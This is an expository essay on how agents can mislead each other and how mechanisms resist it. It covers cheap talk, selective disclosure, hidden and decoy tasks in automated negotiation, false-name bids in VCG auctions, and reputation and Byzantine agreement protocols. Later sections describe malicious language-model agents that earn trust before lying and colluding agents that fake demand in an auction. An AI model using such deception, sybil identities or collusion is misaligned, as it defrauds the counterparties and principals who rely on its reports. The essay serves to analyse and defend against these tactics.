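A receiver that interprets a message part by part can also be misled when every part is true. Suppose a supplier's offer contains "version: 2" and "safety test: passed", but version 1 is the one that passed. The supplier is selling version 2, and one of its products did pass, but a receiver that simply combines the two parts will conclude that version 2 is safe.

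The philosopher Shane Steinert-Threlkeld calls a language "trivially compositional" if the meaning of a message is always the conjunction of its parts' meanings. LaCroix reports that Steinert-Threlkeld proved composition must be trivial under three conditions: the agents communicate about a fixed set of states, they aim only to identify the true one, and their messages have a fixed length, with signals from fixed sets. A standard offer form can easily meet all three. Such a form doesn't show which version "passed" applies to unless its designer adds a field for the version tested.

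Even then, the receiver has to compare two fields, which Freeborn's minimalist cannot do. Let p₁ and p₂ be the weight that "on offer: version 1" and "on offer: version 2" give to ordering over not ordering. Let c₁ and c₂ be the corresponding weights for "version tested: 1" and "version tested: 2". The buyer should order when the versions match and refuse when they don't:

p₁ + c₁ > 0 and p₂ + c₂ > 0

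p₁ + c₂ < 0 and p₂ + c₁ < 0

Adding the two conditions on the top line gives p₁ + p₂ + c₁ + c₂ > 0. Adding the two on the bottom line makes the same total less than 0, so no set of weights can satisfy all four conditions.

In this case, with only two acts to choose from, the generalist can learn rules of the form "one or the other but not both" but the minimalist cannot, although Freeborn suggests that both could. The minimalist would need an extra layer of processing between the components and the choice, which Freeborn mentions as a possible extension. A whole-message receiver can learn that a particular mismatched message leads to bad orders. The generalist can handle both false fields and misleading combinations, but it has more to store. For the four-field form, it would track a total of 1,295 single values, partial combinations and complete messages.

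With some components, a receiver also cannot confine its doubt to one field. *Compositional Signaling in a Complex World* (2016) studies agents learning a function word, a signal that changes the meaning of another signal. In the game the paper introduced, the word works like "not". Freeborn points out that if a receiver thinks an unknown component is equally likely to affirm or negate the rest, it may learn nothing from the whole message. The same would apply to a certificate with a status field that can read "valid" or "revoked". A buyer who doesn't know whether to believe the status cannot learn much from the test result either, even if the result is genuine.

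### Claims that compare

Discounting the quality field while keeping the stock field makes sense only if the supplier has no motive to lie about stock. A supplier that wants an order whatever its goods are like has a motive to exaggerate everything, and cheap talk on a single scale then conveys nothing. But *Comparative cheap talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2007) showed that a sender who would exaggerate on every issue can often rank the issues credibly. For example, a professor who would call every student excellent can still tell an employer which of two is better.

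Suppose the supplier sells parts A and B, whose qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. It wants the buyer to estimate each part's quality as highly as possible. If the buyer believes the message "A is better", it estimates A's quality at 2/3 and B's at 1/3. The message "B is better" reverses the estimates. They add up to 1 either way, so the supplier gains nothing by lying about the order. A ranking of more parts gives the buyer more information. The best of nine such parts has an expected quality of 0.9, and with a very large number of parts, the buyer can estimate each one's quality almost exactly from a full ranking.

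The ranking stops being credible if the supplier earns twice as much commission on A as on B. If its payoff is 2A + B, where A and B are the buyer's estimates, it prefers to say "A is better" whatever the truth. Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that rankings can remain credible when the differences between issues are small, but often do not when the differences are larger. This supplier cares only about the buyer's estimates, so any extra commission on A would make its ranking not credible.

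In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, the same two economists show how the buyer can correct for a known bias. Picture every possible pair of qualities as a point in a square, with a line through the middle dividing the points into two regions. The supplier's message tells the buyer which region the true point is in. Rotating the line half a turn swaps the regions, so whichever message was worth more to the supplier is now worth less. Somewhere along the way, the two must have been worth the same. In this example, that happens when the supplier says "B" if

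quality of B > 0.5 + 0.65 × (quality of A − 0.5)

and "A" otherwise.

| Message | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Value to supplier (2A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple ranking, "A is better" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Simple ranking, "B is better" | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Corrected, "A" | 0.61 | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| Corrected, "B" | 0.39 | 0.72 | 1.50 |

Praising A now raises its estimate only slightly and lowers B's by twice that amount. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some informative arrangement of this kind exists for any distribution of qualities and any bias, provided that the buyer knows the supplier's preferences and these don't depend on the true qualities. If the supplier's payoff is a weighted sum of the estimates, as here, a series of finer and finer comparisons can reveal almost everything except that sum, so the buyer can learn a lot about how A compares with B but not how good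 the supplier's products are overall.

### When one conflict spoils another field

In *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin (2007) show that communication is limited because talk about one dimension often reveals something about the others.

For example, suppose the buyer and supplier both want each batch to go by the right route, slow or fast, and each loses 1 if it goes by the wrong one. They disagree only about quality, which the supplier wants to exaggerate. Of the batches that should go by the slow route, 80% are high quality, compared with 30% of those that should go by the fast route. If the buyer believes the route field, writing "slow" instead of "fast" raises the buyer's estimate of the probability that the batch is high quality by 0.5. If the supplier's gain is k times the increase in that estimate, it gains 0.5k by writing "slow" for a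 batch that should go fast, and loses 1 because the batch takes the wrong route. When k is more than 2, the supplier therefore does better by lying about the route, even though both want the batch to take the right one.

A buyer that judges each field independently would not draw this inference about quality, which removes the supplier's motive to lie. But it would also discard true information whenever the supplier was honest.

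*Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin's working paper, shows that once the conflict is large enough, a slight change in the situation would destroy any informative equilibrium. A supplement to the 2007 article extends these limits to a broad family of preferences similar to Crawford and Sobel's. The apparent contradiction with *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* comes from a difference between the senders. Levy and Razin's sender prefers different acts in different states, while Chakraborty and Harbaugh's wants the same thing in every state.

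The two results also differ less than they seem to, because as the conflict grows, preferences of the kind Crawford and Sobel used become more like those of a sender who wants the same thing in every state. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the gain from deviating from their equilibrium then shrinks towards zero. A small penalty for lying might therefore be enough to keep such a supplier honest about comparisons, even where strict equilibrium fails.

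### Two senders with different biases

The buyer can do much better with a second informant. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two senders with different biases can usually reveal everything together, however large their conflicts with the receiver.

Suppose the buyer must decide how much to spend on a part (P) and on shipping it (S). The supplier's agent and the carrier's agent both know the right amounts, p and s. The supplier would like the buyer to overspend on the part by b, but has no bias about shipping, so it loses

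(P − p − b)² + (S − s)²

The carrier wants the buyer to overspend on shipping but has no bias about the part. The buyer should base its shipping budget on the supplier's report and its part budget, P, on the carrier's report. The supplier then can't influence P, so it does best by reporting s truthfully, however large b is. The same reasoning applies to the carrier.

Real biases are unlikely to fall so neatly on separate items. The method still works as long as they point in different directions, because the buyer can ask each agent about the combination of amounts on which it has no bias. Battaglini's 1999 working paper also shows that the arrangement survives a small chance that a sender has mistaken the true state. His motivating example, however, fits the theorem only loosely. When the US House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, environmental groups supplied evidence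 about health and the car industry supplied evidence about jobs. To follow the theorem, legislators would have asked each side about the other's concern instead of its own.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, studied what happens when the possible amounts are limited. If the buyer has 100 to spend, the carrier might report that the part needs 80 while the supplier reports that shipping needs 30. One of them must be lying, and the buyer needs a response that doesn't reward either. If the buyer can spend leftover money on something else, it can keep shipping at 30 and cut the part to 70. A lying supplier would then get less for the part than if it had been honest, and a lying carrier would get no more for shipping.

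Now suppose the buyer must divide the whole 100 between the part and shipping, and both agents have large biases. The supplier reports that the part needs 70, and the carrier reports that shipping needs 50. Spending more than 50 on the part would reward the supplier if it lied, and spending less than 70 would reward the carrier if it lied. Every division does at least one of these, so the agents cannot both be honest in every state. Ambrus and Takahashi show that, in general, when biases are large, full honesty requires some outcome that can punish both senders for contradicting each other. When biases are small enough relative to the range of possible states, full honesty is always possible.

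Some of these equilibria depend on the buyer responding to contradictory reports in implausible ways. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore consider a continuity condition on the buyer's beliefs. Under this condition, if there are two dimensions and the set of possible states has a smooth boundary, as a disc does, full honesty fails for biases of any size unless they point in the same direction. Battaglini's method also assumes that the senders act separately. A company that ran both the supplier's agent and the carrier's agent could coordinate their lies.

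### Blank fields

Sometimes a supplier can prove a claim but may also leave the field blank. In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately argued that such silence unravels, because the buyer comes to treat a blank as the worst result. Suppose test scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely and the buyer pays a price equal to the score it expects.

| Scores left blank | Price for a blank | Scores whose suppliers would now publish |
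|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Withholding can survive, as Sobel noted, if a supplier might never have run the test. Suppose half of all suppliers never did. Their goods are worth 3 on average, and suppliers with scores of 1 or 2 can hide among them. The price for a blank is then

(0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.5) / 0.7 = 2.57

where 0.2 is the share of suppliers that are hiding a score. Those with 1 or 2 gain by saying nothing, and untested suppliers lose some of what their goods are worth.

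The cost of publishing can also stop the unravelling. If publishing costs 0.6, a supplier with a score of 2 would keep only 1.4 by publishing, so it prefers to leave the field blank and receive 1.5. The unravelling also stops if the buyer draws no conclusion from a blank and keeps paying 3. Suppliers with scores of 1 and 2 then stay silent, and the buyer overpays them by 1.5 on average.

A part-by-part buyer could easily make the mistake of inferring nothing from a blank field. Freeborn's information-preserving receiver treats an unfamiliar component as independent of everything else, which protects what it has learned about the other fields. If it treated a blank the same way, suppliers could hide bad scores by omitting them. The buyer needs to learn "blank" as a separate value, which raises the number of values it tracks from 20 to 24. A market operator could also ban blanks and require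 untested suppliers to write "not tested". A supplier hiding a bad score would then have to make a false statement, which an audit of its test records could expose.

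## Lying about task lists and bundles in automated negotiation

Agents that divide work between them exchange lists of tasks, and an agent can add false tasks to its list or leave out real ones. Suppose two delivery companies both have parcels for the same street. One van could take them all, so the companies' agents negotiate over who goes. Each agent knows only its own list and must rely on what the other reports. An agent that misreports its list may get a deal in which the other company does most of the driving. Researchers in mechanism design, the branch of game theory that develops rules for such negotiations, look for ways to divide the work so that agents gain nothing by misreporting.

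### Tasks, costs and deals

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) calls this kind of setting a task-oriented domain. It has a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function c that gives the cost of carrying out any set of tasks. Adding tasks to a set never lowers its cost. Each agent can do its own tasks alone if the negotiation fails, so it never has to accept a deal that leaves it worse off.

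The main example is a pair of postmen who set out from a post office, deliver letters and walk back. Each wants only to walk as short a distance as possible, and they can swap letters freely before they leave. Both declare their letters at the same time, and the protocol uses these declarations to pick the deal with the largest product of the two postmen's gains, following John Nash's theory of bargaining. A postman's gain is the distance he would walk to deliver his own letters alone minus the distance he can expect to walk under the deal. If several deals tie, the protocol chooses one of them at random.

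The rules can allow different kinds of deal:

- A pure deal is a fixed division of the tasks.
- A mixed deal adds a weighted coin toss that decides which agent does which part.
- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one part contains every task and the other is empty.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider three kinds of lie. An agent can hide a real task. It can also declare a task that does not exist, which is called a decoy if the agent can produce it when asked and a phantom if it cannot. For example, a postman who claims to have an imaginary letter is declaring a decoy if he can write one on the spot. Asking for evidence therefore exposes phantoms but not decoys.

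### Two postmen and two houses

Suppose both postmen have letters for the same two houses, which stand on separate roads, 1 km and 2 km from the post office. Alone, each would walk 6 km. With a pure deal, one goes to the near house, walks 2 km and gains 4, and the other goes to the far house, walks 4 km and gains 2. The protocol decides at random who goes where, so each expects to gain 3.

Now postman 1 hides his letter for the near house. Delivering his declared list alone would take only 4 km, so he would appear to gain nothing by going to the far house. The protocol therefore sends him to the near house, where he delivers the hidden letter without walking any farther and gains 4.

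Postman 1 could also declare the two real letters and a phantom one for an address 3 km beyond the near house. His partner would have to travel 8 km to go there, more than the partner's whole round, so postman 1 has to take that road himself. He turns back at the near house and again gains 4. The partner cannot check whether he delivered the phantom letter.

With an all-or-nothing deal, neither lie works. Let a and b be the costs of the two declared lists, and let c now stand for the cost of doing everything on both. The protocol splits the declared saving equally, which means that agent 1 does everything with probability

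p = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2c)

Hiding the near letter lowers this probability from 1/2 to 1/3. But whenever postman 1 wins the toss and could have stayed at the post office, he has to walk 2 km to deliver the hidden letter. Claiming a phantom letter raises the probability to 3/4, but the rest of the time the partner asks for a letter that does not exist.

| Postman 1's declaration | His gain, pure deal | His gain, all-or-nothing deal |
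|---|---|---|
| True list | 3 | 3 |
| Near letter hidden | 4 | 2.67 |
| Phantom letter added | 4 | 1.50, before any penalty |

A liar can also take the partner's whole gain. In *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (1989), Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a ring road 8 units long on which honest postmen gain 4 each. With pure deals, one postman can gain 6 by hiding a letter, which leaves the other with nothing. With a coin toss, the same lie reduces the liar's gain to 3.75.

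### Which lies can pay

Whether a lie can pay also depends on the cost function. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes, each of which contains the next:

- Subadditive: combining two sets of tasks never costs more than doing them separately, so c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). The postmen's rounds are subadditive because, at worst, one postman can walk both rounds in turn.
- Concave: an extra set of tasks Z adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set within it. If X is part of Y, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X). Database queries that can reuse each other's results are concave.
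- Modular: only the overlap saves anything, so c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). Sending faxes is modular if agents pay for each connection and can then send any number of pages.

The table lists the lies that pay in at least one case of each kind.

| Deals allowed | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden |
| Any mixed | hidden, decoy, unpunished phantom | hidden | hidden |
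| All-or-nothing only | decoy, unpunished phantom | none | none |

A large enough penalty removes the motive to invent a phantom task, because the lie can be discovered. If a coin toss can give every task to the partner, there is always some chance that the partner will ask for the phantom task and find that it doesn't exist.

The two-house example also shows why hiding a letter can benefit an agent when any mixed deal is allowed. After postman 1 hides the near letter, the all-or-nothing deal ties with one that simply sends him to the near house. He gains 2.67 from the first and 4 from the second. If the protocol picks either with equal probability, his expected gain is 3.33, more than the 3 he would get by being honest. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that no undetectable lie is beneficial if the agents always settle on the all-or-nothing deal, and conjectured that the same held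 for all mixed deals. The conjecture was wrong, because *The case of the lying postman* (1993) reported that hiding letters can be beneficial with mixed deals.

### Why concave costs remove the motive

In a concave domain, an agent cannot gain by adding decoys to its task list. If agent 1 adds them, they increase the cost of its own list, a, by at least as much as the cost of the combined list, c. The declared saving is a + b − c, where b is the cost of the partner's list, so it stays the same or rises, and so does the partner's half of it. The partner's gain is real, because the calculation already counts the decoys it might have to carry out. Since inventing tasks cannot increase the real saving that the two agents share, agent 1's own gain stays the same or falls.

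Hiding a task fails for a different reason. The lie makes the liar less likely to have to do the combined job, but whenever the partner does that job, the liar still has to do the hidden task separately. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that with all-or-nothing deals, this extra work at least cancels the benefit in every subadditive domain. In concave domains, they extend the result to any combination of hidden, phantom and decoy tasks.

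The postmen's domain is concave if the road map is a tree, meaning that there is only one route between any two places, but it is not concave in general. On a tree, adding an address lengthens the round by twice the address's distance from the nearest point on the existing round, and extending the round first can never increase that distance. *The case of the lying postman* states that decoys never benefit the liar on trees, but this can only be true of deals with a coin toss. With pure deals, a decoy beyond the near house works just as well as the phantom did.

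### Decoys on the liar's own route

On a map with loops, a decoy can add little to the liar's walk but a lot to everyone else's. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, postman 1 has letters for four addresses and would walk 6 units alone, while postman 2 has letters for two and would walk 4. Either could deliver all the letters by walking 7. If both are honest, postman 1 makes all the deliveries with probability 9/14, and each postman saves an average of 1.5 units.

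Postman 1 then invents a letter for an address he can pass on his own round. The length of his own round stays at 6, but the combined round takes other roads, so the extra stop lengthens it to 9. Since the decoy adds nothing to the smaller set and 2 to the larger one, costs are not concave here. Postman 1's probability of doing everything falls to 11/18. If he has to do everything, he leaves out the decoy and walks 7. His gain rises to 1.72, and his partner's falls to 0.5. Their combined gain falls by 0.78 because the partner sometimes walks an extra 2 to deliver the decoy.

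Postman 1 doesn't need to know where his partner's letters are going, only that a is greater than b. A decoy that leaves a unchanged can only raise c, which moves p towards 1/2. Since p starts above 1/2 when a is greater than b, the decoy either helps him or makes no difference. If a were less than b, the same trick would hurt him because p would rise towards 1/2.

### More agents and more names

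In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the analysis to any number of agents and reach the same table. In a three-postman version of the decoy example, the liar's gain rises from 2.33 to 2.62, while the other two postmen's gains each fall from 2.33 to 1.67. In one theorem, they state that no lie benefits the liar in concave domains with any mixed deal. This must be a mistake, since in their own example of a hiding lie under mixed deals, the liar's gain rises from 6.67 to 6.96. In their table and the surrounding discussion, they limit the result to all-or-nothing deals.

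The extension creates a new problem because, with mixed or all-or-nothing deals, the protocol divides the total saving equally among the agents, whatever each contributes. In one of Yagodnick and Rosenschein's examples, two postmen with identical rounds save 8 between them. Another postman, who delivers on a separate road, still gets a third of that saving, so the first two would do better to leave him out.

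Splitting the saving equally also rewards an agent for posing as two, which the table of lies does not cover. Suppose postman 1 in the two-house example registers under two names, one with the near letter and one with the far letter. The declared lists cost 2, 4 and 6, and one postman could do everything for 6. The saving is 2 + 4 + 6 − 6 = 6, so each of the three names gets 2. Postman 1 collects 4, compared with 3 under a single name. He gains even though he declares every letter truthfully and the domain is modular with all-or-nothing deals, where no lie about tasks can benefit an agent.

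Dividing the savings by the Shapley value, which Yagodnick and Rosenschein also study, removes the advantage in this case. The Shapley value credits each agent with the average saving it brings when the agents join in a random order. With the two houses, this means splitting the cost of each trip between the names that declared a letter for it, so Postman 1 bears a cost of 3 whether he uses one name or two.

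### Auctions for bundles

The postmen settle their shares by tossing coins, but agents that can pay each other can use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed its payment rule. Each bidder states what it would pay for each good or bundle of goods, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total stated value. Each winner then pays the amount by which its presence reduces the total value the other bidders get.

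A bidder's payoff is therefore

(its own value + the others' stated value) − (the others' best total without it)

The bidder cannot influence the last term. If the bidder states its true value, the auctioneer maximises the sum in the first bracket, so no other bid can do better. This holds whatever the others bid, which is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium provides.

The guarantee assumes that each bidder has one identity. Makoto Yokoo and colleagues showed that it fails when a bidder can submit bids under several identities, called false-name bids. Suppose X bids 10 for goods A and B together, and Y values the pair at 8. If Y bids honestly, X wins and pays 8, the value Y would have had if X had not bid.

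Y instead opens two accounts and bids 9 for A under one name and 9 for B under the other. These bids total 18, which beats X's 10, so the auctioneer gives the goods to Y's two accounts. Without the account bidding on A, the other bidders' best total would be X's 10, but with it they get only 9, the value the second account stated for B. The account bidding on A therefore pays the difference of 1, and by the same calculation so does the account bidding on B.

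| | Winner | X's gain | Y's gain | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y bids honestly | X | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Y bids under two names | Y | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The trick works even if Y does not exaggerate its total value. If Y valued the pair at 12 and bid honestly, it would win and pay 10. If it split the 12 into two bids of 6 under different names, it would pay 4 under each, or 8 in total.

The trick is risky if Y doesn't know what X will bid. With two bids of 9, Y pays 2 × (X's bid − 9) whenever X bids between 9 and 18. If X bids 15, Y pays 12 for a pair it values at 8. Raising the false bids protects Y against X, but if another bidder wants A or B alone, Y would then have to pay at least that rival's bid.

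The two accounts succeed because each adds more to the total when the other is present. Adding the account that bids on A leaves the best total at 10 if X is the only other bidder, but raises it from 10 to 18 if the account that bids on B is already there. Yokoo and colleagues proved that the VCG auction is safe from false names when a bidder never adds more to the total because others have joined. This condition has the same form as concavity of task costs. They also proved that no auction for bundles can rule out false-name bids in general and still always give the goods to whoever values them most.

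### What the theorems assume

The results on task lists assume that both agents use the same cost function. Two delivery companies would rarely know each other's fuel bills, deadlines or spare capacity, so one could declare its true parcels but overstate the cost of delivering them. The table leaves out this lie. All-or-nothing deals also require each agent to be able to do all the work. A postman who can carry any number of letters can do this, but a company with one small van can't. Zlotkin and Rosenschein noted in 1989 that dividing the letters may get them delivered sooner, which matters if time has a cost.

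The agents must also keep to the deal once they have made it, and if the deal depends on a coin toss, they need one that neither can rig. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that each agent can verify the other's commitments and that someone can enforce them. In an open system, the loser of the toss may disappear, just as players in the board game Diplomacy can break any deal they propose.

Penalties deter agents from inventing phantoms only if agents keep the same identity. If the decoy in the four-address example were a phantom, the partner would ask for it with probability 7/18. The liar gains only 0.22 from the lie, so a penalty worth about 0.6 units of walking would deter it. But even the unlimited penalty that Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed in 1989 has no effect on an agent that can abandon its name and register again. Their model also ignores earlier negotiations, so a record of past lies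 has no effect.

Task-oriented domains also exclude side effects. One postman's round never blocks the other's or delivers the other's letters by accident. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, give the example of a couple with one car, which either could drive to work if the other did not need it. In such cases an agent can be worse off because the other exists, and it can no longer safely fall back on doing its own tasks alone. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (1991) that an agent can also benefit from lying in a world of blocks where agents' goals may conflict.

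VCG auctions let bidders keep their values private, but they need an auctioneer that calculates the payments honestly and bidders that do not collude. In an auction the seller keeps the payments, but a group of agents using the same rule to make a joint decision has to send them outside the group, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein count as waste. VCG auctions also do not reward truthful reports about things that nobody can check, such as the quality of a past delivery. Those reports require a different kind of payment.

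A market operator could limit false names by tying each account to a registered company. This would stop a program from opening a thousand accounts in a minute, but a company that expects to gain enough can still bid through a subsidiary.

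## Reputation, agreement protocols and payments for truthful reports

A buyer that deals with the same supplier many times can compare each report with the goods that arrive and decide how much to trust the next one. If several buyers hear from the same supplier, they can compare what it told each of them. Even if nobody can check a report, a market operator can pay for it according to how well it predicts what others report. Each method makes some lies unprofitable or harmless, but there is a known way to evade each one.

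### Scoring a sender's record

Suppose r of a supplier's past reports were true and s were false. The obvious estimate of the chance that its next report is true is r/(r + s), but this would make a supplier with a single true report look perfect. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, allow for short records by treating this chance, p, as unknown. If every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the probability of each p after the record is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. The average p is then

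∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This average is the supplier's reputation score. It starts at 0.5, rises to 0.67 after one true report, and approaches r/(r + s) as the record grows.

The buyer can keep a separate score for each field. A supplier that has been right about stock 10 times out of 10 and about quality 6 times out of 10 scores 11/12 = 0.92 on stock and 7/12 = 0.58 on quality. A single score for all 20 reports would be 17/22 = 0.77. With that single score, a buyer that acts only on reports it is at least 75% sure of would believe the quality field, even though it has been wrong 4 times out of 10. *AgentReputation* (2026) calls for the same separation in reputation systems for language-model agents, so that skill at debugging is not taken as evidence of skill at security audits.

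Separate reputation scores for each field still penalize only false statements. A genuine inspection record from before a flood counts as a true report, even if the flood damaged the goods, and a blank field doesn't count unless the buyer decides to score it. A supplier with second-grade goods could therefore protect its quality score by leaving the quality field blank.

### Ratings from other buyers

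A new buyer has no record of its own and must ask others, who may have reasons to lie. In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a buyer asks others for their ratings only when its own record is too short for a confident estimate. The buyer judges each rater by comparing that rater's similar past ratings with what happened afterwards.

Suppose a rater reports that a carrier kept 9 of 10 promises, which gives a score of 10/12 = 0.83. The buyer divides the scale into five equal bands and looks up earlier occasions when this rater gave an agent a score in the top band, from 0.8 to 1. It counts how often those agents then kept their promises to the buyer. From these counts it calculates ρ, the probability that their true rate of keeping promises lies in the same band. ρ is 0.68 if they kept 9 promises out of 10, and 0.01 if they kept 5 out of 10.

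The buyer then moves the rating towards complete ignorance, which corresponds to an average of 0.5 and a wide spread:

adjusted average = 0.5 + ρ × (reported average − 0.5)

It adjusts the standard deviation in the same way and converts the result back into counts. With ρ = 0.68, the report of 9 kept promises and 1 broken one counts as about 3.7 kept and 0.8 broken. With ρ = 0.01, it counts as almost nothing. The adjustment also limits the influence of raters who exaggerate their experience. At ρ = 0.68, a claim of 9,000 kept promises out of 10,000 counts as only about 17 observations.

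Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS in a simulated market with 101 providers and 20 raters, in which lying raters reversed the score, turning 0.9 into 0.1. They compared it with a version of the beta system that ignores ratings far from the average. With half the raters lying, both methods did better than a buyer that assumed 0.5 for every provider. With all 20 lying, both did worse than that buyer, although TRAVOS did better than the beta system and improved with experience. A buyer that noticed the pattern could recover the true score from a rater who always reverses it, but TRAVOS only learns to ignore such raters.

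Every rater in a market could plausibly be lying. Teacy and colleagues point out that if no rater has dealt with a new supplier, only those with a motive to lie will offer an opinion.

### Attacks on reputation

Reputation deters a supplier from lying only if the supplier would lose more in future trade than the lie brings in. A supplier can therefore earn trust through low-priced honest sales and then use it to tell one large lie. Jøsang and Ismail cite three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. The sale fell through when the buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

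One remedy is for the buyer to weight each rating by the value of that sale as a fraction of the deal it is considering. A hundred honest $10 sales then add up to less than a hundredth of a success towards the painting, and the seller's score is 0.50, the same as a newcomer's.

A long record also protects a supplier that starts to lie repeatedly. After 100 true reports, it takes 33 lies in a row to bring the score below 0.75. Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of old reports by multiplying r and s by a forgetting factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 0.9, three lies in a row are enough. But three true reports then bring the score back above 0.75, and even a supplier that never lies cannot score more than 0.92.

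A supplier can also escape a bad record by changing its name. With ten true reports and ten false ones, it scores 0.5 and needs 22 true reports in a row to reach 0.75. Under a new name it also starts at 0.5, but needs only two. The operator could start newcomers lower, for example by scoring them (r + 1)/(r + s + 10). They would then start at 0.1 and need 26 true reports in a row to reach 0.75, but this would also slow down honest newcomers.

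*The Civilization Framework* proposes attaching reputation to a person together with all the agents that act for them instead, so that anyone who changes names loses the trust those agents have earned. It acknowledges that nothing prevents one person from running several such identities. The threat of losing a good reputation also does little to deter someone who never had one.

Colluding raters can praise each other, or one owner can run several accounts that pose as independent raters. TRAVOS copes with a rater that lies consistently, but it assumes that agents' behaviour does not change over time, so a rater could mislead it by being accurate for months and lying only when a partner needs a good rating. Ignoring ratings far from the average also fails once colluders are the majority.

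*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose agents bid and comment in an online auction until a real buyer concludes that demand is high. The buyer has learned nothing new about the item. The buyer also cannot tell from the bidders' messages whether they are independent, and would need to know this to judge how much weight to give their apparent agreement.

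### Trust between language-model agents

Language models can often pick out a reliable peer from a record of past interactions. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. On GPQA, a harder set of science questions, larger models such as Gemini 3 Flash stayed above 85%. Small models scored between 40% and 52.5%, compared with 25% by chance.

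A good record is less useful if agents earn trust in order to abuse it. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of ten language-model agents, three of them malicious, that answered the same questions. In some attacks the malicious agents answered honestly until they had a good reputation. In others they submitted different arguments for the same wrong answer. The paper's method for combining the answers, also called MiniRep, reduces an agent's weight if its current answer looks wrong or manipulative, however good its record. It also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model.

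On competition mathematics, MiniRep was right 62% of the time under attack, compared with 54% for beta reputation, the best of the seven alternatives. Its advantage on other tasks was small or absent. In eight programming tests where the attackers first built up trust, it beat the best alternative by 1 to 3 percentage points in five, tied with it in two and lost to it by 3 points in one.

On mathematics, MiniRep led by 7.6 points under attack and by 7.5 points when nobody was attacking. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from checking the current answers, and little of it from resisting dishonest agents, which makes the result weaker evidence about reputation than it seems.

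Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation systems work poorly for groups of agents that give a joint answer, because those systems rate the visible outcome of a deal between two parties and a joint answer doesn't show what each agent contributed. A market with structured offers is closer to the two-party setting, since the buyer can check each field of an offer against what was delivered. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory of each agent's reliability, notes that TRAVOS and similar models mostly keep statistics over predefined categories of interaction. The fields of an offer provide such categories.

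### When a sender tells different receivers different things

Suppose a supplier must tell two warehouses, A and B, whether to recall a batch or sell it, and the warehouses must both do the same. A dishonest supplier could tell one to recall and the other to sell. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, including different messages to different receivers. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which the generals of a Byzantine army must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

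- All honest receivers act on the same value.
- If the sender is honest, they act on the value it sent.

The same researchers had introduced the problem two years earlier in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport). Two cases show that three computers exchanging unsigned messages cannot reliably agree if one of them is faulty. Before that paper, engineers generally assumed that three computers were enough to cope with one fault.

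| | Supplier tells A | Supplier tells B | B tells A that it heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is lying | recall | recall | sell |
| Supplier is lying | recall | sell | sell |

In both cases A receives "recall" from the supplier and "sell" from B. In the first case the supplier is honest, so A must recall the batch. Since A cannot tell the cases apart, it must also recall in the second. By the same argument with the warehouses swapped, B must do what the supplier told it, so in the second case B sells while A recalls, even though both are honest.

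In general, a protocol needs more than 3m participants to cope with m liars. Suppose a protocol allowed six participants to cope with two liars. Three computers could then run it by playing two participants each. A single dishonest computer would control only two of the six, so the protocol would still succeed. But three computers cannot cope with one liar, so no such protocol exists. The same argument rules out 3m or fewer participants for any m.

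Four participants can tolerate one liar. The supplier sends its instruction to three warehouses, each warehouse tells the other two what it heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports it has. If one warehouse lies, the other two still have two true copies each. If the supplier lies, all three warehouses are honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision, using an agreed default if there is no majority. With more liars, the warehouses must also pass on the reports they receive from each other, and the number of messages grows quickly, from 9 for four participants with one liar to 156 for seven with two.

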